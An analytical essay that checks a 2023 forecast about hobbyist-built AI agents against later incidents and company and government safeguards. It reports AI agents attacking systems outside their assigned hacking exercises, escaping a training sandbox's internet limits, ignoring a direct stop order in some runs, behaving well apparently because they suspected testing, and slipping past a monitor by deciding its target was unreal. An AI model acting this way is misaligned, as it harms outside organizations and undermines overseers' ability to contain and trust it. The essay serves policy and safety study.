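The low numbers are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason it wrote down was practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. The high figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

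### Power-seeking, or just finishing the job?

Mythos 5 created accounts and tried to get a foothold in other people's software because these might lead to the flag. Those were instrumental goals in the ordinary sense. But Hayum expected agents to gather power whatever their goal, and a hacking exercise is a poor test of that because gaining access is the assignment. His own example of the program that wrote itself a web plugin had the same weakness.

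Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably biased towards completing its assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. The effect of the DO NOT ATTACK section fits that reading. This direct order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, whereas evidence about who would get hurt changed nothing. An agent determined to gain power for its own purposes would have less reason to obey. The model still attacked in the other three samples, although the order was in the summary of past work and not in the user's instructions, where limits on a task usually go.

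The programmer Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given that the testers had left internet access on and turned the safeguards off. Those settings explain how the attack was possible, but not why the model chose targets outside the exercise or why most runs stayed inside it.

A cleaner experiment would give an agent a dull job, such as sorting invoices, with the same chances to pick up extra accounts and access. Another would cancel the task halfway through and check whether the agent gave up what it had gained. Until such tests give a clear result, the evidence supports only a narrower version of Hayum's forecast, that capable agents sometimes commit serious violations to finish a job. It doesn't show that they seek power in general, and it falls well short of supporting the word "everywhere" in his warning.

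### Labs and outsiders

Hayum worried more about careless outsiders than about the labs, and outsiders have done damage. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. This is close to what Hayum feared from API access, except that the attackers were professional spies rather than careless hobbyists.

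Open-weight models could make such work harder to stop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Researchers did this as a demonstration, but a criminal could download the same model.

Yet some of the most striking cases of agents acting on their own have come from the companies' own testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe, so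 such incidents seem to be rare.

OpenAI halted work twice within a few months. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the pause to an incident in which the company's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and to early signs that its upcoming model Astra might cross OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability.

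The second pause came after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. It had just disclosed separate incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to the Associated Press report in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The chatbot was a harmless destination, but the agent had got past a barrier meant to contain it, at a company with far more safety staff than any hobbyist has.

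Even self-improvement, which Hayum associated with hobbyists' programs, seems further along inside AI companies. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

This evidence doesn't settle whether labs or outsiders are more dangerous. Labs keep logs, search them and sometimes publish what they find, while a hobbyist may never notice an agent's misconduct, let alone report it. Labs also run their strongest models before anyone else can, often with safeguards deliberately turned off, so they will tend to see new kinds of misconduct first. Hayum's contrast between careful labs and careless outsiders has held up badly. But his argument depended only on the weaker claim that safe conduct inside the labs would not be enough, which the espionage case supports.

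## What did he propose, and has any of it been done?

Hayum's post ends with six ways to reduce the risk. He said he was "not deeply invested" in any of them and only wanted to list every option he could think of. But he leaned towards tighter checks on API customers, which he thought OpenAI should consider "right away". He thought trying to detect dangerous agents once they were running was a much worse place to start.

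AI companies have since adopted versions of several of his ideas, mostly to stop people from using their models for hacking. The companies now sell agents themselves and have not tried to stop people from building them.

### Withholding the strongest models

Hayum's first option was to keep the most powerful models off the API so that people couldn't build agents on them. He called this "obviously harsh" and expected it to work for only about a year, until an open-weight model caught up. In the meantime, hobbyists' agents would be weaker, and people who cared about safety would probably have the better models.

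He also wrote that if the decision were his, the discovery of tool use, longer memory and self-prompting would probably be enough for him not to release GPT-5. He hoped that OpenAI withholding it would shock everyone, perhaps even China, into slowing down. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) lists agents among the advances that the model brought together.

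In 2026 companies did start holding models back from general release, because the models could threaten computer security. On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partner organizations and over 40 others that maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with strong safeguards.

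In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limited preview began on 26 June. On 8 July, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the wide release was due the next day.

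OpenAI then delayed GPT-6 Astra on its own initiative. On 7 August, the company had disclosed early signs of the model's hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed those signs, and OpenAI put Astra at its highest danger level. On 3 September it released the model to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

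These delays lasted weeks, and each ended with the company selling API access. Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations, but it sells the same underlying model to anyone as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit what it does in areas such as hacking and biology. So a hobbyist can build an agent on one of the strongest models in the world.

### Checking customers and their code

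Under Hayum's second option, OpenAI would run a background check on anyone who wanted API access, to confirm who they were and to track their "relevant attitudes and beliefs" about AI. Customers would also hand over all the code they meant to run with GPT-4, and OpenAI's models would scan it for agents that might seek power. Hayum admitted that people might not hand over everything, and he thought OpenAI might need to build a new software system and keep all use of GPT-4 inside it. He expected an outcry from the open-source community but thought demand was so high that people would accept the rules.

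OpenAI introduced the identity checks two years later, in April 2025, through a "Verified Organisation" status for access to some upcoming models, as Singh reported in Business Standard. Verification required a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, allow a person to verify only one account or organization and may require a selfie. Businesses may have to supply official documents and explain how they intend to use OpenAI's products.

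The checks are much stricter for security work, where a customer wants the model to help with tasks it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

- Defense Access is for people who protect systems and analyse malware. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that test defences by attacking them with permission. They must attest that they run background checks and provide evidence of their expertise. At most 75 people in each organization can use it.
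- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and the limit is 25 people.

OpenAI has two comparable levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An individual can apply for Blue, but needs a physical security key as well as an identity check. Only organizations can apply for Red, and only Red customers get fewer refusals from Astra.

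Hayum was right about the demand. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). As that headline suggests, one drawback of vetting is that two companies decide which defenders receive the best tools. Applicants also have little recourse. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the company had rejected them without giving a reason after their ID had passed. This is one customer's account, but OpenAI tells applicants that it cannot manually override a result or give further details about a decision.

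Neither company's published requirements include questions about an applicant's beliefs about AI. That part of the proposal would have intruded on people's privacy for very little benefit. Anyone can lie about an opinion, which is harder to check than a passport, and dangerous applicants have the most reason to lie. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million customers were dangerous, and a questionnaire flagged 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. The company would also have a record of its customers' opinions about its industry, which it could use to shut out critics.

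Hayum's own example counts against the test. The developer of AutoGPT, whose views on empathizing with AI worried Hayum so much, would presumably have failed it, yet AutoGPT did no serious harm. The test would also have passed a spy with the approved opinions.

The published requirements don't include submitting source code either. However, Anthropic has restricted the kind of key Hayum complained about, which gives its holder more or less free rein. Customers with Red Team or Specialized Access can't use ordinary API keys, and from 15 December 2026 those with Defense Access can't either. This makes stolen credentials less of a problem, but it doesn't show Anthropic what a customer's program will do.

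### Watching for agents

Option 3 was to detect agents while they were running or afterwards. A program that keeps calling GPT-4 makes far more API calls than a person typing questions, so Hayum thought heavy use "should be a clear marker". He admitted that this would work only if each person were limited to one API key. He also suggested searching Twitter, GitHub and forums, where hobbyists showed off their work, and training an AI system to recognize code that was likely to produce an agent. OpenAI could ban the user if the stakes were low, but he wrote that it might already be too late if they were high.

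Call volume was a reasonable signal in April 2023, when few ordinary customers had a reason to run a model in a loop. It stopped being one when companies began selling products that work this way. A coding agent may call a model hundreds of times to fix one bug. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced an "ultra" mode in which the model hands parts of a job to further agents, so one user request sets off many calls. An alarm based on volume would now mostly flag OpenAI's biggest customers. Searching public posts would also turn up mostly ordinary users, because so many programmers now post about their agents.

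Companies look at what the model is doing instead of counting calls. In GPT-5.6, automated classifiers check answers on hacking and biology as the model writes them. In riskier cases, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account, because a single question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or a defender, and the difference may only show up over many conversations. This is more useful than a call count, but the company reads more of users' conversations. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

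Both companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most of the people behind them were using AI to speed up familiar scams, hacking and propaganda. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a case closer to Hayum's subject, in which a criminal used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Both companies' reports mainly cover people with bad intentions, so a harmless hobbyist whose agent quietly collects more access than it needs would not fit in either.

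OpenAI's monitoring of Astra comes closer to covering that hobbyist. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop it automatically. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues, while an API task stops. So a program checks the agent's reasoning even when its owner doesn't. Such monitoring can still fail if an agent convinces itself that its target isn't real, as Mythos 5 did in the UK tests.

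It also raises false alarms. OpenAI warned that it might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks "in which an agent is running for an extended period". Although long unattended runs are now a selling point, they can still attract attention.

### Training models to refuse

Hayum's fourth option was to train language models to detect when someone was using them to build a self-improving agent, and to refuse. The company could then flag or ban the account. He thought this shouldn't be very difficult, given how well companies had already taught models to handle politically sensitive questions. But the training depended on people rating the model's answers, and because only experts could tell whether code was dangerous, the ratings might be very expensive. He also expected open-source developers to produce models as capable as GPT-4 without this training.

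The labs did the opposite. They train models to plan, use tools and keep working for hours, and they compete on how well the models do it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described Astra as bringing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. Even if raters had been free, it seems unlikely that a company would have used them to make its main product worse.

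AI companies still refuse some uses of their models, but to prevent narrower dangers. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids customers to use its services to compromise computer systems, including by otherwise legitimate techniques if the user has malicious intent or no permission. Even customers in Anthropic's most trusted level may not use Claude for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. These rules concern the purpose of the work and whether a system's owner has agreed to it, so a customer who builds a self-prompting agent to sort invoices doesn't break them.

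OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies add classifiers because training alone lets some forbidden requests through. In 2023, one commenter under *Risks from GPT-4 Byproduct of Recursively Optimizing AIs* suggested much the same thing, a smaller model on top of the large one to govern its safety.

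The labs also train agents to stay within the limits of a task, which is probably closer to what Hayum wanted than refusing to build agents. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the exercise, and Astra never did. But Astra targeted outsiders in the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, so a perfect score on a company's own test doesn't carry over to every situation.

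### Persuading the builders

As his fifth option, Hayum suggested that some people might decide that building these agents was morally wrong if they understood the risks clearly and stopped thinking of AI as a kind of person. He doubted that this would work, and added that relying on people to be safe voluntarily wasn't a long-term solution anyway.

There is little sign that argument has discouraged hobbyists. Even when an agent builder asked Hayum's readers for reasons to stop, nobody made a real attempt to offer any. Events have had more effect on politicians. Under option 3, Hayum wondered whether enough prominent examples would worry people "in the right places". In August 2026, after security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, American lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model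 over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Those examples came from AI companies, though, not from the hobbyists Hayum had been watching.

### Government oversight

Hayum's last option was a "massive scale government oversight program". He thought it was politically unpopular and likely to lead to a world that many people, including him, would rather avoid. He wanted to explore it only if no other options were left.

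The laws passed since then are more modest. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power, from 2 August 2026, to fine companies that break them.

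California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into another company's servers without harming anyone may fall outside that category.

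Both laws impose duties on the developers of large models. Someone who writes a wrapper around Claude or GPT-6 at home has no duties under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. So these laws mainly regulate the companies that Hayum thought were at least trying to be careful. That is less of a mistake than it would have seemed to him in 2023, because some of the worst incidents since then have happened inside those companies.

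The US federal government has acted more forcefully, though not through a law of this kind. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that CyberScoop called "scaled-back". It lets companies volunteer to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). Ten days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days.

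This is an argument for identity checks, since a company that can't tell its customers apart has to treat them all alike. It also supports some of Hayum's dislike of government control. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring them back. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". OpenAI objected to government-controlled access as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a transparent process.

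### What still makes sense now that labs sell agents

Refusing to help build agents and treating heavy use as suspicious are no longer realistic, because either would now interfere with a large share of ordinary programming.

Identity checks still make sense for the few skills that one bad customer could use to do enormous damage. They are much less useful against Hayum's careless hobbyist, who would pass them and means no harm. Automatic monitoring would work better there because it doesn't depend on the builder paying attention. If only one of Hayum's ideas could be applied to everyone who builds on a company's API, this updated version of option 3 would be the best choice, even though he ranked detection below customer checks.

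None of this covers an agent that runs on a downloaded model. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so holding a model back gains months at most. That time can help a great deal if somebody uses it. The Glasswing partners could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. An agent's tendency to overstep its task can't be patched like a software flaw, and a delay would help only if researchers used it for testing and training.

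That leaves government, the option Hayum liked least. Nobody can add a monitor to every copy of a downloaded model, so any testing has to happen before release. The EU requires the most powerful models to be evaluated, including open-weight ones, while the American early-access scheme is voluntary. A requirement to test such models before release would be a far smaller programme than the one he feared.
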